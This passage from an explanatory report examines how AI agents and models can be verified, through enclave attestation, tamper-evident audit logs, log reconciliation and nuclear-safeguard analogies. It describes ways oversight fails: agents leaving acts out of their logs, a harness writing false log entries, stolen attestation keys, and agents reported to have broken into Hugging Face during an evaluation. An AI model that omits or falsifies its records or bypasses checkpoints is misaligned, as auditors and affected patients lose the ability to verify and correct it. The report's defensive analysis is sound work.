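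Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro, Amazon's enclave technology, and ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They compressed the model because the enclave could use only ordinary processors and had little memory. They compared the enclave version with the same compressed model outside an enclave and with the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for such work.

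| | Processor with enclave | Processor without enclave, same number of cores | GPU without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

By these prices the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, which is the ratio for a processor without an enclave.) At these speeds the enclave would need about four and a half minutes to write a letter of 500 tokens, and the GPU under three seconds. That delay might be tolerable for a test that runs once per version, but not for a ward. Most of the cost comes from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues have not built a version that uses GPUs with their own enclave features, but they expect it to cost as little as five times the normal price.

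The attestation also doesn't prove that a compressed model behaves like the full one. The protocol lets a developer test the compressed model and deploy the full one, and the enclave signs a statement that it made the compressed version from the full model. Schnabl and colleagues treat the test as a valid approximation for the full model, but in their measurements the full model scored 7.5 points higher on the knowledge test. Some of that gap reflects a difference in how much text the two set-ups could handle. Compression might change a safety test score by less or more.

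### Apple's public log and the TRACE record

A signed hash is useful only if somebody knows what software it stands for. For this reason, Apple keeps a public log of the software images used in Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests from customers' devices on its own servers. Schnabl and colleagues compare their design to Apple's because publication lets anyone rebuild and inspect the exact environment. Publication also makes it hard for an operator to show auditors one version and quietly run another, since the second version's hash would be missing from the log.

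Apple designs the chips, writes the software and owns the servers. In the terms of RFC 9334, it is the endorser, the reference value provider and the operator of the attester. Outsiders can check the published software, but they depend on Apple, the company they are checking, for the claim that the chips measure that software correctly.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format for recording what an agent ran and under which policy, intended to extend attestation from models to agents. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over governance of the format. It is less clear who will host the technical work. The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports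 that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

The sample record in the TRACE project's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) contains a hash of the model's weights, a measurement of the software environment, a hash of the policy in force and whether the system was enforcing it, a label for the sensitivity of the data, a hash of the transcript of the agent's calls to outside tools, and the number of those calls. One signature covers the whole record, and a reader can check it without contacting the issuer.

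After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OPAQUE argued for such a format on the grounds that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. That argument is sound, but OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, goes further and says that with general adoption of TRACE "we can … prove what they actually did". This is true only of acts that pass through the attested software. If the agent calls a tool by another route, the transcript will omit the call, and the hash will preserve an incomplete transcript. As in the hospital's own record system, completeness depends on a checkpoint that the agent cannot bypass.

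Some fields in a signed record are not measurements. The "confidential" label on the data is somebody's judgement, and the hash of the weights is a measurement only if the enclave loaded the weights itself. The sample record names Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model that agents normally reach over a network. An enclave that runs only the agent's own software can't hash weights on somebody else's machine, so it would have to copy a value that the developer supplied. The hospital's vendor would be in this position if it rents its model. The sample also has a time of issue but no nonce, so its reader has to trust a clock. Birkholz and colleagues warn that for many enclaves the only available clock is outside the protected area.

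TRACE is still a developer preview, and its first version was released without a measurement of its running cost. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's software library within ten weeks. That suggests interest, but it doesn't show how many organisations use the records to make decisions. The first version supports enclaves on Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100 chip. Researchers had broken the guarantees of all three makers' technologies eight months before its launch.

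### What the attacks of 2025 broke

In September and October 2025, academic teams published three attacks on trusted execution environments. Each requires somebody to open the server and fit a small device between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Technologies affected | Cost of equipment | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | $50 | Access to protected memory and, on Intel, the keys that sign attestations |
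| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Up to $1,000 | Protected data and the keys that sign attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory, and through them Nvidia's GPU protection | Under $1,000 | The keys that sign attestations |

A team from KU Leuven and two British universities developed Battering RAM. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that their $50 device passes all trust checks at startup and turns malicious later. KU Leuven (2025) says attackers could reach the motherboard through maintenance staff or government surveillance, and that the attack leaves no trace. WireTap and TEE.fail came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. The equipment company Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the devices used in Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000.

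The TEE.fail attack matters most for governance. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers took attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted, and used them to run unprotected AI workloads while passing Nvidia's checks.

A stolen signing key is worse than stolen data from one server, because whoever holds the key can sign any hash together with any nonce. The hospital's checks then all succeed without proving anything, since the software behind the report could be on an unprotected machine anywhere. A verifier can normally respond to a known flaw by rejecting machines with outdated software, but that doesn't help when the stolen key belongs to an up-to-date machine. If the theft leaves no trace, the verifier also doesn't know which key to reject.

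The chip makers replied that they had never promised protection against this. Intel said that its memory encryption does not cover physical attacks of this kind, as it had stated in 2021, and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD likewise said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about an attack from a team that included three of the Battering RAM researchers.

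Intel and AMD are right about what their technical documents said. But these products are sold mainly on the promise that customers need not trust the company that runs the server, and that company can physically open the server at any time. Specialists relied on this broader promise too. A few months before the attacks, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that full memory encryption would keep physical attackers away from data in use. The three attacks targeted Intel and AMD technologies, not the Amazon enclaves in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, but the prototype's design is also meant to run on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

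Newer hardware has only partly helped. Intel says that a memory-integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but its own notice lists both generations as affected by TEE.fail. AMD has shown that it can fix some problems outside its stated scope by offering updates, from December 2025, for a different flaw that also requires physical access (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

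Tom's Hardware describes another attack, Fabricked, that lets a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports on AMD systems. The attack works through the motherboard's firmware, which the host controls. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so AMD can't dismiss this attack as out of scope.

### When the machine's owner is the party being checked

Governance often has to deal with an owner who may want to cheat and has unlimited time alone with the machine. Most buyers of confidential computing worry instead about hackers, or about one dishonest administrator at a cloud company that wants to keep its customers. Birkholz and colleagues recognise the problem of untrusted owners. They say that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to extract its keys, and that a verifier may reasonably trust devices on its own premises and distrust those that others own.

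The hospital could follow that advice by running the vendor's enclave on a server in its own basement. But the vendor would have reason to object, because the hospital would then have physical access to a machine that holds the vendor's secret weights. A data centre that neither of them owns would suit both better.

Many vendors already work this way, since they rent servers from a cloud company. To forge a report, the hospital's vendor would have to get a device into a building it doesn't control, or obtain a stolen key from someone else. Intel says platform owners can identify their machines by the certificates they hold. A cloud company could therefore give the hospital a list of the machines in its guarded buildings, and the hospital could reject reports from any others. The hospital would then rely on the cloud company's signed statement as well as the chip's, which seems reasonable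 if the cloud company gains nothing from the vendor's fraud.

A state or a large AI developer that owns its data centres could take the keys from its own machines for less than the price of a laptop. In Mahran's terms, the attestation then becomes a channel that the governed party controls, and it is no better as evidence than the officer's certificate. Running the same test on hardware from several makers would force a cheat to break each of them, but TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD, so the extra protection may be small. Using several makers also puts secrets at greater risk, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them. A verifier facing such an owner needs physical seals, inspections of the machines or measurements from outside. Proposals to verify treaties through the chips themselves face the same problem.

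Attestation is still useful when an owner is honest but careless. Schnabl and colleagues note that it would catch a company that deployed the wrong version of a model by accident, a mistake that an officer signing a certificate could easily miss. It also makes deliberate cheating harder to pass off as a mistake. An officer who signs a false certificate can claim to have been misinformed, but an owner who cheats by fitting a device to a server's memory can't plausibly call it an accident, and the technicians who fitted it could talk. That risk is probably enough to deter a vendor with a contract to lose, but much less of a threat to a government that can keep its technicians quiet.

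## How is an audit trail made hard to falsify, and what can still be missing from it?

An attestation shows the hospital which software the vendor was running, but not what the agent did with it. The hospital needs an audit trail for that, and only the vendor can keep one on the vendor's servers. Suppose the contract requires the vendor to log every action the agent takes there and hand over the log each quarter. If the log is an ordinary text file, anyone with an administrator's password can open it in June and change a line from March, and the hospital would probably never notice.

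Cryptographers have worked on the problem of falsified audit trails since the 1990s and have mostly solved it. Their methods make it very hard to change an entry without leaving evidence, but they do almost nothing about acts that were never logged, which are the bigger problem for AI agents.

### Chaining the entries

In a *hash chain*, the logging software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash together. If *e*ᵢ is entry number *i* and *h*ᵢ is its hash, then

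*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

where H is a public hash function. Suppose the agent blanks a patient's allergy list, and somebody at the vendor later rewrites the entry to hide it. The hashes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Text after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Read record 4417" | a3f1 | "Read record 4417" | a3f1 |
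| 2 | "Blanked allergy list 4417" | 7c0e | "Corrected allergy list 4417" | d852 |
| 3 | "Read record 4418" | 19b6 | "Read record 4418" | e40a |

If a forger changes only the text of entry 2, the entry's hash no longer matches. If the forger replaces that hash too, entry 3's hash stops matching, even though its text is unchanged, and so on to the end of the log.

But H is public, so the forger can recompute every later hash and present a valid chain. The hospital will detect the forgery only if someone the vendor doesn't control has kept the original final hash, 19b6.

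### Erasing old keys

If the hospital collects the final hash once a day, an intruder can still rewrite up to a day of entries. To protect those entries, the logging machine can attach to each one a tag that nobody can produce without a secret key. But an intruder who takes over the machine will find the key there and could use it to tag forged versions of old entries.

Bellare and Yee (1997), in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*, proposed that the machine should keep replacing its key and erase the old one. In a simple version, the machine makes a new key after each entry by hashing the current one:

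*k*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*k*ᵢ)

Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who steals *k*₅₀₀ cannot compute *k*₄₉₉, though they can forge entry 500 and everything after it. An auditor who has kept *k*₁ safe can regenerate every key and check every tag.

In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) built a fuller logging system on the same idea. They acknowledged that once an intruder controls the machine, no scheme of this kind can guarantee that the machine's later log entries are accurate. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) accept the same limit for their logging system for AI agents.

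The intruder can also delete entries 481 to 499. Without *k*₄₈₁, the intruder cannot write a replacement for entry 481, so the log has to stop at 480. The auditor will catch this only by knowing that the log should have been longer.

A more basic weakness is that erasing keys only protects an honest vendor's log from a later intruder. A dishonest vendor can keep a copy of *k*₁ from the start and rewrite any entry. If the hospital generates *k*₁ and keeps a copy, the hospital could forge entries too, and the vendor could say so in court. To guard against the vendor, the hospital has to move evidence of the log's contents outside the vendor's control soon after each entry is written.

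### Merkle trees

To check a chain against its final hash, the verifier needs the whole log. That is awkward if the hospital wants to show a regulator one entry and all the others concern other patients. A *Merkle tree*, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, solves this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing those results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the *root*. With four entries,

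*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)

*root* = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the hospital gives the regulator the entry along with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The regulator hashes the entry to get *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, combines that with *h*₁₂, and compares the result with the known root. This is an *inclusion proof*. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in length, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

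A *consistency proof*, which is about as short, shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, with new ones added only at the end. No comparably short proof can show that an entry is absent from a log ordered by time. To confirm that no deletions were logged in March, the hospital still has to read all of that month's entries.

### Witnesses

All of these proofs depend on the reader having the right root. They would all still succeed if the vendor gave the hospital an old root from 20 March and left out everything the agent did in the last eleven days. They would also succeed if the vendor kept two logs that agree until 20 March and then diverge, and showed one to the hospital and the other to the regulator.

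Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how well different designs detect such tampering by altering a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A bare hash chain detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions. It missed those at the last event because no later event contained its hash. It detected none of the forks, in which two versions of a log share a beginning and then diverge, because each version is valid by itself. The nine detections also somewhat overstate the protection a bare chain provides. The simulated forger must have left the later hashes unchanged, since a forger who recomputed them would have escaped detection at every position.

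A *witness* is an outside party that countersigns the current state of a log so that nobody can later rewrite it unnoticed. The vendor regularly sends the witness its latest root, the number of entries and a consistency proof. The witness checks that the log extends the one it last signed, then signs and dates the new root. It never has to see the entries. If the hospital and the regulator accept only recent roots signed by the witness, the vendor cannot cut the log short or maintain two versions unless the witness signs incompatible roots.

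Several witnesses are safer than one. Suppose there are five, and readers accept a root only if three have signed it. Two incompatible roots would need six signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to cheat by signing both. If readers require four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to cheat, but the log can't get a new root accepted when two of the five are offline.

The witnesses also have to be independent of the vendor. Abak (2026) proposes *AIREP*, a format for recording what AI systems decide and do, and warns that different signing keys don't show independence, because one company can hold several. The format requires each verifier to decide explicitly which witnesses to accept. A witness could still collude, and verifiers would discover that only by comparing the roots they each received.

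Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain instead of witnesses. Their system publishes one 32-byte hash per batch of events, which anyone can later check a log against. Using these hashes, they detected every fork. Publishing more often costs more but leaves fewer recent events exposed. For 100,000 events at one per second, they project a cost of $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum if the system publishes every 100 seconds, and $22.95 if it publishes every 10. Publishing every 100 seconds on Ethereum itself would cost $6,885.

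They recommend this mainly for parties who never agreed on a neutral intermediary. The hospital and its vendor already have a contract, so they could name a witness in it and probably wouldn't need a blockchain.

### Certificate Transparency

The best evidence that this approach works comes from website security. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site sends a *certificate*, a statement that a particular key belongs to that site, signed by a company called a certificate authority. Browsers trust a long list of authorities, and in 2011 any of them could issue a certificate for any site without the owner finding out.

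In July 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered every Google address. Somebody then used the Google certificate to impersonate Google to people at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the Google one and did not tell the public. The fraud became public in late August, after a Gmail user in Iran asked about a warning from Chrome. The browser had detected the false certificate because it happened to have a built-in list of the keys Google used.

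DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found signs of tampering in the logs and concluded that a lack of suspicious entries did not rule out unauthorized activity. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt by the end of September.

Three Google engineers, Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), published the standard for *Certificate Transparency*. Certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a set time, usually a day, and the website presents that promise along with the certificate. Chrome has refused new certificates without such promises since 2018, and the other main browsers later adopted similar rules.

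The system has exposed unauthorized certificates from much larger companies than DigiNotar. In September 2015, Google found in the public logs that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec said it was a test. Further searches turned up many more such certificates, and browsers eventually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

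Cryptography explains only part of this success. Anyone can search the public entries, and domain owners have a strong reason to do so, because a false certificate for their site endangers their customers. Browsers also refuse certificates that are missing from the logs, so an authority gains little by leaving one out. This refusal largely solves the problem of omissions, at least for certificates that an attacker wants to use against an up-to-date browser.

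Public certificate logs still depend on someone checking them. In September 2025, Cloudflare learned that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued twelve unauthorised certificates for one of Cloudflare's best-known addresses since February 2024. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare, which sells internet security and runs its own service for monitoring these logs, acknowledged that it had failed to notice them.

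An agent's log normally has none of these advantages. The hospital cannot publish it, few people have a reason to read it, and the agent's actions take effect whether or not anybody logs them.

### What two designs record about agents

For each action, the Agent Flight Recorder stores what the model proposed, which safety rules the software checked, who approved the action, what command ran and what changed as a result. It also stores what the agent had read, which versions of the code were in use and which other agent, if any, had delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

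Separate fields make a log much easier to search. In one simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the moment when a safety rule had evaluated a destructive command. A keyword search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just the relevant entry. They wrote the incident and the queries themselves, so an investigator with a real incident and a good search tool might see a smaller difference.

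The overhead is small. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes with every protection switched on, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. If the hospital's vendor used this system for the agent's 1,206 operations in March, recording them would take about 0.06 seconds and 620 kilobytes. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because the machine had to prepare a blockchain transaction, which it could do in the background. Most of these measurements come from synthetic workloads, and the only real data covers 38 events from a coding agent.

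AIREP specifies what each record is evidence of. Suppose the hospital orders the vendor to stop the agent, and the vendor replies that the agent "was stopped". That could mean that a manager decided to stop it, that a server sent the command, that the agent's software carried it out, or that somebody checked and found the agent idle. AIREP has a separate record type for each of these (Decision, Control, Execution and Effect), and a record of one never counts as evidence of the next. The format also stores hashes of the authorised action and of the action the software reports carrying out, so an auditor can see whether they match.

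Abak grades the records at three levels:

| Level | What the verifier learns | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The record is well formed and its hashes match | Anyone could have fabricated it |
| Authenticated | It also carries a signature from a key that the verifier accepts | The signer could have lied, or dropped the latest records |
| Witnessed | An accepted witness has also signed a recent state of the log | The signer could have lied, or never recorded an act at all |

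As Abak puts it, "A valid signature does not make a producer honest." An executor can sign a false report that it stopped the agent, and a witness will then protect that report from alteration.

AIREP is experimental, and Abak has not measured how fast it runs or how much storage it needs. An early version was ambiguous about which bytes a signature should cover, and an outside programmer who implemented it found that other reasonable readings of the specification failed verification. The current version specifies exactly which bytes to sign, but Abak reports no test of that version in which one outsider's software checked records produced by another outsider's software.

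### Acts that nobody logged

Neither design guarantees a complete log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because an action that bypasses their recorder leaves no record to protect.

Zhao proves that better cryptography cannot reveal an act that an agent leaves out of its log. If the agent commits one forbidden act and omits it, the log is identical, including every hash and signature, to the log of a month without the act, and a witness would have signed the same roots. A verifier who reads only the log can therefore never soundly conclude that the agent followed the rule. The proof assumes that no independent record would show the omitted act, so the only solution is to obtain such a record.

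Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated the problem on aider, a coding agent, by adding a hash chain to its log and then making its harness write false entries. The harness left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness computed the hashes after it had falsified the text.

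Logs can also omit events without anyone intending it. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks. In 19 of 28 runs driven by GPT-5.5, the log lacked tool calls that the model had attempted. For example, if the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The rejected calls never ran, so no damage went unrecorded. But the log looked orderly, and an auditor who used it to find out what the model had attempted would have got the wrong answer.

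Dai and colleagues checked 365 unaltered logs and found 33 that would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. But none of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

An entry can also leave out important details. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records that an agent queried a database, but not what it asked for or what came back. The paper calls such an action covered but not recoverable. Standards may not prevent this. According to Zhao, a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force lists seven minimum fields for an agent's audit record, which do not include details such as the recipient of an email.

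### Comparing two logs

The practical test for missing entries is *reconciliation*, comparing the agent's log with the log of whatever the agent acted on, much as accountants check a company's books against its bank statements. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes this test even for systems with a checkpoint, since an act might have bypassed the checkpoint. The comparison covers a period declared in advance, and a single unmatched act proves that the agent's log is incomplete. The proposal is conceptual and reports no measurements.

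Suppose the hospital tries this for March. Its record system logged 1,206 operations under the agent's account, while the vendor's log of the agent lists 1,204 operations on that system. Each log includes an identifying number for each operation it lists, and the hospital uses these numbers to match the entries.

| | In the record system's log | Not in the record system's log |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's log | 1,201 | 3 |
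| Not in the agent's log | 5 | Unknown |

The totals differ by only two, but eight entries have no match, so comparing totals would have hidden most of the problem. The three entries that appear only in the agent's log may be requests that timed out before they reached the database, or somebody may have invented them. Suppose two of the five entries that appear only in the record system's log turn out to be operations that the vendor's clock placed just after midnight on 1 April. The other three are updates to patient records, and the vendor has to explain why its log omits them.

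The hospital should use a computer to match every entry. An auditor who checked 100 of the record system's 1,206 entries at random would have about a 35% chance of picking at least one of the five unmatched entries.

The number of unmatched acts does not show who was responsible for them. In one of Zhao's worked examples, a mail gateway records four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao leaves the verdict on that email open until another record identifies the sender. The hospital can avoid this uncertainty about the sender by giving the agent an account that nobody else can use.

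Dai and colleagues provide the best evidence that reconciliation works on agents. Their test environment kept a ledger, outside the harness, of what the harness and the model exchanged and what the harness ran. They compared each log with the ledger to find entries that the harness had left out or made up. They fixed the comparison rules before the logs existed. The comparison detected 64 of 66 altered logs and raised no false alarms on 84 clean ones. On another set of logs, in five formats, it detected 109 of 115.

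Dai and colleagues controlled the environment and made only one alteration to each log. The hospital cannot install a ledger on the vendor's servers, but if the vendor rents its model from a developer, the developer may already hold one. In the set of runs with 84 clean logs, the model provider's stored copy of every call matched the researchers' ledger exactly. A hospital could ask for a contract that lets an auditor see the developer's copy. That copy would show what the agent's software sent to the model and what came back, but not whether the software also sent patient data somewhere else.

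Comparing the logs cannot reveal an act that appears in neither, so that cell is marked "Unknown". The comparison also covers only the agent's work on the hospital's record system, where the vendor knows the hospital keeps its own log. The vendor could record that work perfectly and still keep poor records of activity on its own servers. A mismatch is therefore strong evidence that the vendor's log is unreliable, but a perfect match is weaker evidence that the rest of the log is reliable.

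Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the checkpoint inside an attested enclave, though they have not built this. Doing so would make the checkpoint harder to bypass but would have the same weaknesses as other attestations, including vulnerability to the hardware attacks of 2025.

### Full logs and privacy

A full log of what a medical agent read and wrote contains much of the patients' records, so a log meant to protect those records can also leak them. Logging less reduces this risk, but any field the hospital removes may be the one that distinguishes a correction from an erasure. For the second record, which is used for comparison, Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs. This is sensible when the hospital knows in advance which rule it will check, but less helpful after an incident that nobody foresaw.

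Storing hashes in place of data may not keep the data private. Abak warns that anyone can guess the content behind a hash if there are few possibilities. For example, if the log contains the hash of a seven-digit patient number, an ordinary computer can hash all ten million such numbers within seconds and find the match. Adding a long random value to the number before hashing prevents this, as long as that value stays secret. AIREP's core format does not add one, and Abak says users should not quietly substitute such a scheme for the standard hashes.

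The Agent Flight Recorder keeps the details of each event in an encrypted file, separate from the hash chain, and each event has its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can confirm that the decrypted details match the hashes in the chain without reading the other 997. The other events stay private only if the operator chooses which keys to hand over. The system derives the keys for each batch of events from a single batch key, so a court that obtains the batch key can read the whole batch.

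Separate storage also helps with deletion. An operator cannot remove an entry from a hash chain without breaking it, but a patient may have a legal right to have data erased. The operator can destroy the event's encryption key and leave the hash in place. It must also destroy the batch key, from which it could derive the event's key again, and re-encrypt any other events in that batch that it wants to keep. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies European data protection law. They say compliance depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining data reveals.

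A dishonest vendor can abuse the same feature. If it destroys the keys to embarrassing entries, or loses the encrypted files, the hashes will still prove that the entries existed, but nobody will be able to read them. The hospital should therefore keep its own copy of the encrypted files and leave the keys with a third party, who would release them for an audit and destroy them when the retention period ends.

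## What can be measured from outside, without trusting the governed party's account?

The hospital keeps no log of its own on the vendor's servers, so it would need external telemetry to detect anything done there that the vendor's log omits. That approach has been tested longest in nuclear safeguards, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have for decades measured nuclear material in countries' plants to check that nobody is diverting it to weapons.

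### Counting plutonium

The inspectors' basic method is *material accountancy*, which resembles a stocktake. The plant declares what it holds, receives and ships, and inspectors compare those figures with their own measurements. If *B* is the stock at the start of a period, *R* the receipts, *S* the shipments and *E* the stock that inspectors measure at the end, the material unaccounted for is

*M* = *B* + *R* − *S* − *E*

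Suppose a store starts the quarter with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should hold 125 kg. If the inspectors measure 124.6 kg, then *M* is 0.4 kg, which could be theft or a weighing error.

Seals and cameras save the inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, though it doesn't prevent it. A camera in a tamper-evident case records what happens in the storage hall between visits. If the seal is intact and the recording shows that nobody moved the container, the inspectors can keep relying on last quarter's measurement.

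The IAEA has goals for how much missing nuclear material its inspectors should be able to detect, and how soon. The amount for plutonium is 8 kg. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the definition as roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. An IAEA glossary gives the time as one month for material ready for use in a weapon, such as separated plutonium, three months for weapons-usable material inside radioactive spent fuel, and a year for material that a state would first have to enrich or irradiate.

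These times are based on the harm that the inspectors are trying to prevent. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, they roughly match how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components, assuming it has already built and tested everything else.

Measurement error makes the quantity goal hard to meet at large plants. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel, with a measurement error of 1%. The uncertainty is then 80 kg, so somebody could remove 8 kg without making the books look wrong. A working paper from NPPP (2014), a research project on nuclear proliferation at the University of Texas, reports considerable doubt that the IAEA can meet its goal even at the few fuel-cycle plants that exist.

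### What Iraq left off the books

Accountancy can reveal that declared material is missing, but not that a state has other material it never declared. IAEA inspectors had been checking Iraq's declared plants for years while Iraq built an undeclared nuclear establishment alongside them. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council assigned the agency to verify that Iraq's weapons programme was dismantled. The inspections that followed in 1991 revealed significant nuclear activities that Iraq had not declared (Mayhew, 2023).

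Inside the declared plants, the earlier inspectors would have seen the same things whether or not Iraq had a secret programme. They could not have worked out which was true by weighing those observations more carefully, so they had not necessarily been careless.

The decisive evidence came from other governments, whose overhead images led inspectors to an army barracks where Iraq was keeping equipment from an undisclosed site. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, the agency's director general flew in, and on 7 July 1991 Iraq admitted in a new declaration to enriching uranium. In an interview published by PNNL, a US government laboratory, one inspector called these "dream conditions for verification" because a ceasefire resolution gave the team powers that ordinary inspectors lack. The case is therefore good evidence that a hidden programme can pass routine checks, but weaker evidence that routine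 inspectors could find one.

The Arms Control Association, in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, describes the change that followed as a move from checking only the correctness of a state's declaration to checking its completeness too. Between 1991 and 1993, the agency's governing bodies reaffirmed that existing agreements gave it the right and the duty to check both. The agency's main problem was probably a lack of information and access.

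The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text dates from 1997, requires more reporting and gives inspectors more access. According to the IAEA, a state that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, uranium not yet pure enough for ordinary accounting, certain nuclear waste, and related manufacturing, such as parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs there, which may pick up traces of undeclared enrichment.

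The protocol binds only states that agree to it, and it was not in force in Iran when the country's secret enrichment programme was revealed. An Iranian opposition group named the main site in 2002, and the IAEA confirmed the programme in February 2003. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2015) reports that the agency found a "policy of concealment" that had deceived it for twenty years. The IAEA says that it can give only credible assurance and that absolute assurance is impossible.

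### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, apply the same distinction to the data centres that train and run AI models. Their report, a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, adapts a framework used by the IAEA. It considers a state that may be determined to cheat, and rules on work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for months. To verify that such a state is complying, somebody has to establish four things:

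- The declared clusters did the work that their owners say they did.
- That work complied with the rules, for example because the model had passed a required safety test.
- The declared clusters did no other large jobs.
- There are no large undeclared clusters.

A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these the verifier checks least well. If a regime would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden clusters, the state will hide a cluster, assuming that isn't much more expensive, and the regime's real detection rate will be about 30%. Nuclear safeguards had a similar weakness before 1991, when they covered declared plants well but everything else poorly.

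Chips can be accounted for much as plutonium is, because they are expensive, take up space and can be made by only a few companies. Baker and colleagues prefer to track chips because algorithms and data are easier to hide and electricity has too many other uses. But a verifier has to measure what the chips did as well as where they are, since the same chip can train a permitted model in the morning and a forbidden one in the afternoon.

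### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, which they call layers. They argue that any one of them, if fully developed, could be enough to verify compliance.

| Layer | What the verifier uses | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Signed records that AI chips make of their own work | Several makers sell or have announced chips with such features | Features that resist the chip's owner, and a way to identify disguised models and data |
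| Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips or servers | Taps for ordinary network links | A way to work out from the data what the cluster was computing |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and similar readings | Electricity meters | A reliable way to convert readings into an amount of computing |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Programmes in other fields | Evidence that staff would report a state that watches them |
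| Interviews | Answers that contradict each other or the declaration | Long use in other kinds of inspection | A reliable way to recognise prepared lies |
| National intelligence | Spying, intercepted messages and hacking | Agencies that already do this | A way for other countries to check the findings |

The three layers that depend on people could start soonest because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers (chip features, taps and sensors) until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Chip features have the worst prospects because the party under inspection owns the machine, and because flawed chips could be very expensive to replace. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

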